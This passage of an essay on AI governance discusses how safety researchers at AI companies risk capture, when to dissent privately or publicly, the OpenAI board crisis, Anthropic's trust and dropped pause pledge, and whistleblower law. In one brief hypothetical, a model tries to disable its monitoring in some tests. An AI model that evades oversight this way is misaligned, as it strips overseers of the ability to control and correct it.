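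Companies can also influence safety researchers because the researchers need permission to use the company's best models and to publish their findings. Commenters on Shlegeris's essay warned that an irresponsible company might block research that shows its products to be dangerous. A researcher who expects this may start choosing questions that her managers will tolerate. The company then doesn't need to censor her, and her published work will look independent because no one told her what to write.

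Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts how AI companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academics, nine information management, seven the use of status and seven the capture of the media. These counts don't measure how well each method works, and the interviews were about public policy, not employees. Still, status and control of information could influence a safety researcher at least as easily as an official, because she spends all day at the company.

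Loyalty to colleagues is a harder influence to notice than money. Someone who joins an AI company sees that her colleagues are clever and well-meaning, and critics who know less about the company start to seem unfair. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, describes "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley where people really think their work is for the good of humanity. She adds that someone immersed in them might not even ask the right questions about what benefits the public.

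A safety team's overall view can also change without anyone on the team changing their mind. Suppose a company employs 50 safety staff who are very worried about its plans and 50 who are not. Each year 30 percent of the worried staff leave, but only 10 percent of the others do. After three years, about 17 worried staff and 36 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from a half to a third. If new recruits mostly want to work with the people who stayed, the share will fall further. These numbers are invented, but because departures can shift a team in this way, a company can't prove that it is safe by pointing out that most of its remaining experts are calm.

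Evidence on how often people's values change is thin. Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018) covers fewer than 40 of his acquaintances who had been committed to effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Roughly half were no longer involved after five years. Savoie classified the people himself, and someone can leave a movement without giving up its values, so the figure is weak evidence of the rate of capture inside a company. It does suggest that people should not assume their commitments will be the same in five years.

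Employees may also not know what is happening. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay wrote that information normally flows poorly in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people. Another feared that companies would deliberately isolate their teams, or that AI would let a small trusted group do the important work in secret. In such a company, someone who approves releases based on a summary from the release team has no more real control than an outsider, but her approval reassures people outside.

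### What a seat on OpenAI's board achieved

A board seat should avoid some of these problems, since directors outrank the managers who control what employees see. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, made a large grant to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined that year.

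OpenAI's directors had unusual formal power, because they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. In November 2023 they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. Five days later he was back, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff.

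OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they had too little credibility with employees to persuade them to work for his successor. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Many held equity in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion, and the firing seemed likely to destroy much of that value. The directors also gave no specific public account of what Altman had done, so employees couldn't check the accusation against a leader they knew.

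They may also have known too little about the company. Toner later said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. The law firm that OpenAI's board hired to review the events concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Even if Toner's account is only partly right, a board that depends on the chief executive for information will find it hard to judge him and even harder to convince others that its judgment is right.

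The original seat gave a safety-minded funder a vote and a partial view of the company for about four years. Karnofsky may have improved decisions that never became public, but outsiders can't assess whether he did. By the time the board used its greatest power, the company's dependence on Microsoft and on staff with equity had made that power very hard to use. The directors might have done better if they had prepared a detailed public explanation and won over some senior staff beforehand. One failure doesn't prove that such power is useless, but anyone saving a formal power for a critical period needs to know who must cooperate once it is used.

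### Anthropic's attempt to bind itself

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI because they were concerned that it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They started a frontier company in 2021, and Anthropic still argues that making AI safer requires building more powerful AI, a position that The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* calls a paradox. The company therefore faces the same problem as a safety-minded employee, because it joined a race in order to influence it, and staying in the race changes the choices it can make.

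Anthropic's main protection was meant to be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. In December 2023 the trust elected one of five directors, and Anthropic said it would eventually appoint three of the five, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The company also said the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee.

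By the time of the share sale, the board had seven seats. The trust elects three directors, and other shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding 50.1 percent of the votes. The trust also nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. Boston 25 News reports that the founders are expected to control the committee. The trust therefore fills 43 percent of the seats on its own, down from 60 percent in the 2023 plan. Several summaries of the filing say the trust has a majority, which is true only if the nominating committee agrees.

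Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, will sit on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require an independent committee, but Anthropic is using an exemption for companies that a single holder controls, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees support them. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

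Anthropic defends founder control by saying that investors might otherwise push it to put profit first. Its filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic also warns investors that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, which legally allows directors to refuse a profitable but dangerous plan but doesn't require them to.

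These arrangements protect Anthropic better against capture by shareholders than against a change in the founders themselves. After the OpenAI crisis, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. That would reassure anyone who feared a reckless board, but it also means the trustees would struggle to stop a reckless chief executive. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out that the trustees can't control everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of the directors.

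The company's pledge to pause was a more direct limit. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if their development outpaces the necessary safeguards. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, supporters compared such policies to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way.

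In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace and the world will be no safer. Anthropic takes a similar view of slowing down in general. In September Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress, and Anthropic released a new model ten days later. The company has agreed to host outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling out any further slowdown unless the whole industry takes part.

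Critics can reply that competition was already foreseeable in 2023, and that a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive. When Anthropic went public, it was worth about 375 times as much as when it made the promise, so a pause would have cost its owners far more. Unlike Ulysses, who told his crew not to untie him whatever he said, Anthropic could release itself from the promise by rewriting its own policy.

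The filing, which Anthropic made public in October 2026, shows how much now depends on growth. The company says new models drive its revenue and that constant releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before raising about $107 billion through the share sale and a private placement. It could therefore survive a pause of several months, but it can't meet the later bills without much higher revenue.

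In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, objects that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race towards more independent AI while admitting that safety may not keep up. The founders own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. They have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would still leave them about $4 billion each on average. They sold more than 23 million shares in the listing, for about $1.9 billion.

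None of this proves that Anthropic has been captured. A company that honestly concluded that pausing alone was useless would also have dropped the pledge. Anthropic also included warnings about human extinction in a document meant to attract investors, although companies have a legal reason to disclose their risks. But outsiders can't distinguish an honest change of mind from capture by the company's stated reasons, because a captured company would give the same ones. They can learn more from what it does when safety is expensive. Kreps expects the real test when public benefit conflicts with profit.

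### Outside groups that look like a company's allies

Doubts about a company can spread to people who have never worked there if their funding depends on it. Anthropic has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, to a public benefit fund. The founders' promised donations would add roughly $120 billion. If even a small part of this money goes to AI safety, many research and advocacy groups will depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

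Even if the donors never interfere, the groups' support for a law that Anthropic also supports will persuade officials less. Suppose an official thinks a proposed law is equally likely to be good or bad. An independent group would endorse 80 percent of good laws and 20 percent of bad ones, so its endorsement raises her confidence that the law is good from 50 to 80 percent. If she suspects that another group follows its donors and would endorse 95 percent of good laws and 85 percent of bad ones, its endorsement raises her confidence only to 53 percent. The second group may have studied the law just as carefully, but she can't know that.

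Opponents have used such connections for years. In October 2023 Politico reported that an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI advisers in Congress, and critics said the network's agenda would favour the leading AI companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Such an accusation also hurts any group that reached the same conclusions independently. Anthropic's spending on elections makes the accusation easier to believe.

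Personal connections cause the same problem. TheWrap noted in 2023 that at least two members of Anthropic's trust had ties to effective altruism, as did some of the directors who had removed Altman. Having a few trusted people in many institutions makes it easier to coordinate, but it also makes a small movement look like a conspiracy, and one scandal can damage all of those institutions. The harm may be greatest in a critical period, when governments might want neutral experts to check companies' claims and could reject anyone who has worked for one of the companies or holds its shares.

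A group can protect itself by publishing its sources of income, refusing money from people who hold large stakes in frontier companies, and openly criticising companies when it disagrees with them. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for the whole field. But refusing money from people with such stakes may mean giving up the largest source of funding the field ever gets.

### Setting limits before taking the job

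An employee should decide what would make her object or leave before she joins, when she has no colleagues to disappoint or shares to lose. She should write down events that she could recognise without much interpretation. "I will leave if the company becomes irresponsible" gives her too much freedom to reinterpret it later. A better limit would be "If the company releases a model that failed its own test for helping to make biological weapons, and the board doesn't respond to my written objection within 30 days, I will resign."

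Anthropic's experience with its pledge shows that a limit is weak if its author can quietly change it. She should give copies of her limits to two or three people outside the company who own none of its shares, and agree to explain any change to them before she makes it. She can't tell them company secrets, but she can usually tell them whether she has reached one of her limits. They may also notice changes in her that she can't see.

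| What may be influencing her | A sign that it is working | A precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and equity | She thinks about the share price when deciding whether to object. | Sell shares whenever the rules allow, and keep at least a year's expenses in savings. |
| Need for access | She drops a research question because the answer might annoy her managers. | Agree on publication rights in writing before starting. |
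| Loyalty to colleagues | In public she defends decisions that she opposed in private. | Talk regularly with the outside reviewers. |
| Departure of worried colleagues | Nobody left on her team has the concerns she arrived with. | Ask the people who leave why they left. |
| Limited information | She learns of important decisions when the public does. | Refuse to approve anything that she can't inspect. |

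She should also be able to name a decision from the past year that went differently because of her. If she can't, she may still be building influence for later, but people outside the company who feel safer because she is there are mistaken.

An exit date helps because capture may be invisible to the person it happens to. Let c be the chance in any year that she becomes captured, and suppose that she never recovers. An uncaptured year does one unit of good, while a captured year does k units of harm, because she reassures people who should be worried. After t years, staying is still worthwhile on average only if

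(1 − c)^t > k/(1 + k)

If she has a 10 percent chance of being captured each year, and a captured year does as much harm as an uncaptured year does good, she should leave after about six and a half years. If a captured year does three times as much harm, she should leave after less than three years. If a captured employee does neither good nor harm, k is zero and the formula gives no leaving date, although she could still do more good elsewhere. These rates are guesses, and the formula ignores the influence she gains with seniority, which is a reason to stay longer. She can use the formula to set a date when she will leave by default, unless she can justify staying to her reviewers.

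Giving shares away only partly solves the problem of income. An employee who has promised her equity to charity can't spend it, but she may still want the share price to rise so that the charities get more. Selling the shares and giving away the cash removes that motive. She also needs to read what she signs. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

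Some people can avoid much of this by becoming partial insiders, who have some of an employee's access without being employees. An outside evaluator might test an unreleased model, read internal incident reports and talk to the people who decide on its release, while owning no shares and keeping the right to publish criticism. METR did this kind of work when it investigated AI-assisted research at Anthropic, and the evaluators Anthropic has agreed to host could do more of it.

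Companies grant such access gradually. A researcher can start by getting a good result on a model that anyone can download and then ask a company to let her repeat it on a private one. It helps to be the obvious expert on one narrow topic, to keep confidences and to have good computer security. She may not have to stop criticising the company, since people may overestimate how much criticism reduces their access. She should be more reluctant to give up her right to publish, because it is her main advantage over an employee.

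Partial insiders, such as outside evaluators, have less influence than employees over what happens inside a company. They usually can't change its code or veto a release, and in the last months before a dangerous system is finished, much of the most important work may be installing safeguards, which employees will have to do. Companies can also withdraw access, so an evaluator that relies on one company may become as cautious about criticizing it as any employee. The evaluator will find it easier to be honest if it works with several companies and could keep working if one of them cut it off.

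## Choosing between private influence and public dissent at an AI company

An employee whose company ignores her judgement can continue arguing in private, object in public while staying in her job, or resign, with or without explaining why. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

### Why a threat to leave gives an objection force

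The railways' service stayed bad even though competition from lorries for freight should have forced it to improve. Hirschman's explanation was that the customers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to complain, had switched to lorries. Public money covered the railways' losses, so losing this business hardly hurt them. He called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". Voice includes any attempt to change an organisation from within, from a quiet word with a manager to a protest. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes people stay and use voice when they would otherwise leave.

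An AI company with more investors and job applicants than it needs is in much the same position as the railways. If its most worried employees resign one at a time, it loses its best critics and barely notices.

Exit can also make voice stronger, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. In simplified form, a company that cares only about costs gives way when

pL > C

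where p is the chance, in the managers' eyes, that she will leave if they refuse, L is what her departure would cost them, and C is the cost of doing what she asks. Suppose losing a researcher would cost $5 million in delayed work, and her managers see a 40 percent chance that she will go. They should then accept any request that costs less than $2 million. That might get her an extra safety test, but not a month's delay to a model that earns $50 million a week. Her threat is weaker if she has no savings or other job offer, since p is then low. It is worthless if her managers would be glad to see her go.

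A group of employees can threaten much more than one employee can. The OpenAI staff's threat to quit in 2023 helped bring back Sam Altman partly because Microsoft's offer to hire them made it believable. Google employees also combined protest with quitting in 2018, when about 4,000 signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

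Hirschman also saw how loyalty can make voice harmless. He drew on James Thomson, a former White House official, who described an "effectiveness trap" during the Vietnam War, in which officials with doubts kept quiet to stay effective on later questions. The few who did object became known as the resident doubters, and President Johnson greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Their presence let the government feel that it had heard the other side. A safety team that objects to every release but never threatens consequences may do the same for an AI company.

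### Earning the right to dissent or dissenting from the start

A threat can make managers give way without changing their minds. Two of the main psychological theories of how a minority persuades a group give nearly opposite advice. Hollander (1958) proposed in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* that members earn credit with a group and use it up when they deviate. Credit consists of other members' good impressions of someone, and it determines how far she can depart from their expectations before they punish her. She earns it by being good at the group's work and by meeting its expectations early on. If it runs out, the others stop treating her as a member.

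According to the theory, the same deviation lowers a respected member's standing less than a marginal member's, so a senior researcher can raise an unwelcome objection with less risk than a new colleague can. People also build credit separately with each group, so a researcher may have plenty with the safety team and almost none with the managers who set release dates. A leader can also lose status by playing safe when the group expects something new from her, so a head of safety who never objects is taking a risk too.

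Hollander added that a leader who deviates from the group's expectations may lose status unless the others believe she sincerely wants to belong. This conflicts with Hirschman's advice. A threat to resign gives an employee more power over her managers, but it may also convince her colleagues she no longer fully wants to belong. She can reduce the conflict by making the threat privately, to the person who can grant her request.

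Some evidence supports conforming first. In a 1949 study, Ferenc Merei put older children into established groups of younger ones at a Hungarian nursery. The children who became the most successful leaders began by following the group's habits and only later introduced small changes.

The French psychologist Serge Moscovici thought a minority could succeed without earning any credit, provided it never wavered. In 1969 he, Lage and Naffrechoux tested this with groups of six, each including two actors. According to *Conformity and Deviance*, a textbook chapter, each group judged the colour of 36 blue slides. When the actors called every slide green, 8.42 percent of the other members' answers were "green", and 32 percent of those members gave that answer at least once. When the actors called only 24 of the slides green, 1.25 percent of the other members' answers were "green". In a control group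 without actors, the share was about 0.25 percent.

Consistency therefore increased the effect by a large proportion, but the effect was still small. Unanimous majorities have far more influence. In Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, they led participants to give wrong answers about a third of the time. Minorities also rarely win outright. In mock juries, the side that starts with fewer votes prevails about 5 percent of the time.

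Dissent may change people's private opinions more than they publicly show. Moscovici and his colleagues later tested their participants alone on ambiguous blue-green slides, and those who had sat with consistent dissenters were especially likely to call them green. Maass and Clark (1983) had people read summaries of a discussion of gay rights in which one member disagreed with four. Readers who expected the group to learn their opinions moved towards the majority, while those who expected their opinions to stay secret moved towards the lone dissenter. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) suggested that people avoid openly agreeing with a minority because they would then become deviants too.

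An employee whose objection meets with silence in a meeting may still have persuaded some of her colleagues. To find out, she can ask them one at a time or ask the company to run an anonymous survey. However, some of the more striking evidence that dissenters change people's minds privately is doubtful. In *The influence of the minority on perception*, Sorrentino, King and Leo failed to replicate a 1980 study that seemed to show a minority could change how people perceive colours. They thought participants' suspicion might explain the results.

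Another experiment suggests that dissent can backfire when people have something to lose. Trost, Maass and Kenrick (1992) gave students an argument for compulsory final exams. When the exams would begin only after they had graduated, students found the argument more persuasive from a minority of students than from the majority. When the exams would affect them, the minority's argument made them think harder, but mostly of objections, and did not change their opinions. Like the second group, employees with shares in an AI company have something to lose when a colleague proposes a delay.

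Dissenters can help a group even when nobody joins them. Nemeth and Wachtler (1983) asked groups to find a hidden figure in several drawings. Participants who heard a minority give unusual answers found more correct answers of their own, whether or not the minority was right. A safety researcher who is wrong about one danger may still lead her colleagues to discover another.

In 1982, Bray, Johnson and Chilstrom compared Hollander's strategy of conforming before dissenting with Moscovici's strategy of dissenting throughout. According to later textbooks, both influenced the majority, and conforming first worked better in groups of men. That is a weak reason to wait years before objecting. Dissenters in the laboratory conformed for only minutes, so they lost little time and had no chance to change their own minds.

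Laboratory groups also differ from companies in that they consist mostly of strangers who meet once, have no money at stake and cannot fire anyone. *Minority Influence* notes that research in this field has concentrated on how individuals think about a minority's arguments and whether their attitudes change. At an AI company a few executives decide on releases, so a researcher could persuade a third of the staff without changing the decision. The experiments support being consistent and looking for hidden agreement, but she can't use them to estimate how likely an objection is to succeed.

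### What public dissent has achieved

Six episodes since 2024 give a better idea of what happens when staff at AI companies go public.

| Episode | What people said | What it cost them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". | His post as joint head of the team working on control of superhuman AI. He joined Anthropic within two weeks. | OpenAI dissolved the team and set up a board committee on safety. |
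| Daniel Kokotajlo refuses OpenAI's exit terms, spring 2024 | He would not promise never to criticise the company. | He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth, but kept them. | OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. |
| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | Companies should let staff raise risks with boards, regulators and the public without retaliation. | Little for most of the named signatories, who had already left. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous. | OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy, and California passed legal protections in 2025. |
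| Former OpenAI staff oppose its restructuring, April 2025 | The nonprofit that controlled the company should not give up that control. | Mainly goodwill at their old employer. | In May, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | The American government should support tools for slowing AI development if necessary. | Very little, since company leaders signed too. | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it and continued to develop more powerful models. |
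| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". | His job and his unvested shares. | A senior colleague agreed in public, and a senator promised a bill to pause AI development. |

Kokotajlo's refusal brought the clearest change. The news site Vox obtained and published documents containing OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, so people could see that the terms existed without trusting his judgement about AI. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. The company could fix the problem easily, and refusing to fix it would have damaged its ability to recruit. In terms of Hirschman's trade-off, C was small and the harm from continuing was large.

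Leike had more status inside OpenAI, but his claim was harder for outsiders to check. In 2023 the company had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. When he left, he said the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Only insiders knew how much the team had received, so if OpenAI replied that it took safety seriously, outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right. Leaving did not waste his influence, because he went on to lead similar research at Anthropic.

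The former employees who opposed OpenAI's restructuring could appeal to officials with legal power over it. Because OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge a plan that betrayed its charitable purpose. Twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that it had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people like them. Several also signed an open letter to the two attorneys general. OpenAI said it changed its plan after talking to both offices and hearing from civic leaders.

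The former staff were only one source of pressure, and they did not get everything they wanted. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board but held only about 26 percent of the company's shares. Critics still doubted how much control the nonprofit would have in practice. But only insiders could testify about what the company had promised, and officials could act on that testimony.

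The letter *Pacing the Frontier* shows how a modest request attracts support. It had 1,134 signatories on July 28, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. An employee who signs the same letter as her chief executive has little reason to fear for her job.

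The organisers got this breadth of support by limiting what the letter said. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz praises the wording because it asks only for preparation, avoids words such as "pause" and does not spell out the danger of extinction. This allowed people who disagreed about almost everything else to sign. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

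Such a letter commits a company to very little. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes OpenAI as hoping to "contribute to work led by the U.S. government", which it could say without changing its plans. A month later, OpenAI began training a more powerful model. The letter may have helped in another way. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that it helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. A worried researcher now knows that a thousand colleagues share some of her concern, and they know that she knows, so she should risk less by raising the next objection.

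Coxon gave up more and made a much stronger claim. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity*. Leaving before then let him say he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Yet he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what competition would push it to do later, which outsiders cannot check in advance.

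Coxon also said that people building AI really believe it could kill everyone, a claim that could be checked. His colleague Evan Hubinger replied in public that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports Hubinger's admission that the company does not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All* adds that Hubinger thought Anthropic was doing its best and that current models do not threaten extinction. Neither man would have had the same effect alone, because Coxon's exit attracted the attention, while Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and had every reason to protect it, made the claim easier to believe.

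People who go public also lose control of how others use the attention. *‘Gambling with our lives’* in The Indian Express quoted one reaction accusing Coxon of offering "zero solutions". He had called for companies to coordinate and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but most people saw only the warning. A resignation gets one burst of attention, so the first message should include what the person wants done.

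These six episodes attracted attention and many other resignations did not, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary employee can expect. Staff got results when others could verify what they said and either the company could grant the request without giving up much or an official could force it to. None of the six is known to have stopped a training run or a release.

### Why quiet successes are hard to find

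Private objections have stopped the release of at least one model, which OpenAI scrapped in the autumn of 2026. Outsiders know this only because the press reported it, and they don't know who objected, how often, or what else worried the managers. The model might also have had commercial problems.

When an employee privately persuades her company to change a decision, the public normally never finds out. She has signed a confidentiality agreement, and boasting would lose her the trust that made her effective. Her managers would rather present the decision as their own, and if her objection prevented an accident, there is no accident to report.

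Suppose staff make 100 serious objections in private in a year and 20 of them change a decision, while ten people object in public and two succeed. Both approaches work 20% of the time. But if outsiders hear about all the public successes and only one in twenty of the private ones, they will know of two public successes and one private one, and might conclude that public dissent works better.

Failures of private influence become public more often than successes. Leike revealed when he left OpenAI that he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities. If he had won those arguments, he would probably have stayed and said nothing. The public record is therefore biased against private influence. This doesn't show that private influence usually works, since many people also fail quietly and keep their jobs.

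Government archives occasionally show private influence succeeding. Clark Clifford became American defence secretary in March 1968 with a reputation as a supporter of the Vietnam War. Within weeks he turned against sending more troops and helped persuade Johnson to limit the bombing and seek talks. Hollander's theory would predict this, because a known supporter of the war had credit that a "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" lacked. But the Tet Offensive had just shaken public confidence in the war, and much of the evidence about Clifford's role comes from Clifford and his allies.

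Private persuasion at an AI company can also fail because of competition, however good the arguments are. International Business Times quotes Coxon as saying that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "are locked in a race to get there first". *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei and other executives signed, makes a similar statement about competitive pressure. If this is right, an employee who tells her chief executive that the danger is real may change nothing, because he already believes it and thinks that stopping alone would be useless.

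An employee whose company refuses to fix a fault should find out why. If her managers don't know about the fault or doubt that it is serious, she can give them evidence privately. If they agree with her but fear falling behind competitors, officials could help by imposing the same rule on every company. Reaching those officials may require a public statement or a formal report.

### Deciding whether to speak out

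The employee should first ask whether someone else could check her claim. If she says "In three of twenty tests the model tried to disable its monitoring," colleagues can repeat the tests and regulators can request the results, whereas "The culture has become reckless" depends entirely on her word. If she can't make her concern checkable, she should usually keep gathering evidence, unless other people will confirm what she says.

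Whether the company can reverse the decision determines how long she can wait. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Suppose a private objection would succeed with probability q, and a public one made today with probability P. If she tries privately and fails, she can still go public, but her chance is then only sP, because the company has prepared its answer or the release is closer. Objecting privately first gives her the better overall chance if

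q + (1 − q)sP > P

If P is 20 percent and s is one half, objecting privately first is the better choice as long as it has at least about an 11 percent chance of success. If the decision will be final before she can speak again, s is zero and that chance must be above 20 percent. These figures are invented, and they leave out the harm that going public could do to her career, which is another reason to start in private. She also needs to set a deadline for a reply, because s moves closer to zero with every week she waits.

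The value of an employee keeping her job depends on who would replace her. If she is one of two people who can block a dangerous test, and her successor would approve everything, she should accept many defeats before risking dismissal. If ten colleagues would do the work as carefully, her leaving would do little harm to safety at the company, so she can risk saying more.

Acting with colleagues reduces the danger to each person. It also makes the claim more credible, unless they are all repeating what one of them said. Colleagues can collect signatures privately and publish them only if they reach an agreed minimum, so that nobody is exposed alone. The group should agree on its exact request beforehand. In Moscovici's experiment, dissenters who wavered on a third of the slides lost most of their influence, and managers can easily divide a group whose members want different things.

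The people with the most credibility should speak first, because the same objection would hurt their standing least. But senior staff have the most shares and the closest ties to the executives, so the public warnings often come from junior researchers with little to lose.

Legal protection depends on what she reports and to whom. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against employees who report serious dangers, but it covers only those whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated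 SB 53. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

These protections are limited. SB 53 does not protect someone for posting on social media or talking to a journalist. Coxon, who did pretraining research and addressed the public, would probably have had no protection under it. Another California law covers employees generally if they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal. American labour law protects non-supervisory staff who act together over pay and working conditions, but its protection for warnings about dangers to the public is less certain. Confidentiality agreements may still apply, so an employee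 should talk to a lawyer before copying documents or contacting the press.

Even an employee with a strong legal claim may not be compensated until long after the company has dismissed her. By then she has lost her access, and the release she objected to is probably out. A formal report to the attorney general still has an advantage over a public post, because an official can demand documents that she isn't allowed to publish.

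Staying silent now would also make her later dissent less believable, especially if her job was to object or she had reassured the public. She can avoid most of this damage by sending a dated written objection through the company's channels. This uses up far less of her influence than going public, and it lets her show later that she had the concern at the time. The record should stay on the company's systems unless her lawyer advises otherwise.

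Suppose the researcher who thinks next month's release is unsafe has test results that colleagues can repeat, the model will run on the company's servers, and her successor would be less careful. She should object in writing now, ask two respected colleagues to sign with her, and request a specific fix by a date at least a week before the release. If the company refuses and the danger is serious enough to be covered by SB 53, she can report it to the attorney general while keeping her job. If the company plans to let anyone download the model, she has much less time, because the company couldn't recall it after release.

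## Building positions in government that survive a change of administration

Government officials can do things that no employee of an AI company can, such as write rules that bind every company. But many of their posts depend on who is in power, which an election can change. Someone who builds a position in Washington in 2026 to use during a critical period in 2030 has to keep it through the 2028 presidential election.

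### How long agencies, orders and officials last

Political scientists no longer assume that government agencies almost never die. Herbert Kaufman seemed to confirm that assumption in 1976, when he reported that only 27 of 421 American agencies had ended. But he looked at agencies that existed in 1923 and in 1973, so he missed any that began and ended in between.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) avoided this bias by listing the agencies that the American government created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory and research bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the last day of 1997, which is 59 percent, although the paper reports 62. The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so about 3.8 percent ended per year. If that rate were constant, half of all new agencies would be gone after 18 years.

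An agency was about 67 percent more likely to end in a given year if the sitting president came from a different party than the president in office when it was created. Its risk of ending more than tripled if one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency at its creation and the other party had since taken control of both. Agencies based on a statute were about half as likely to end as those created by a president or department alone.

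Suppose an agency without a statute has a 4 percent risk of ending each year under a friendly president. By Lewis's ratios, its annual risk under an unfriendly president is 6.7 percent, which gives it a 76 percent chance of lasting a four-year term. An agency with a statute would have an 87 percent chance. The true benefit of a statute may be smaller, because Congress tends to write laws for agencies that already have broad support.

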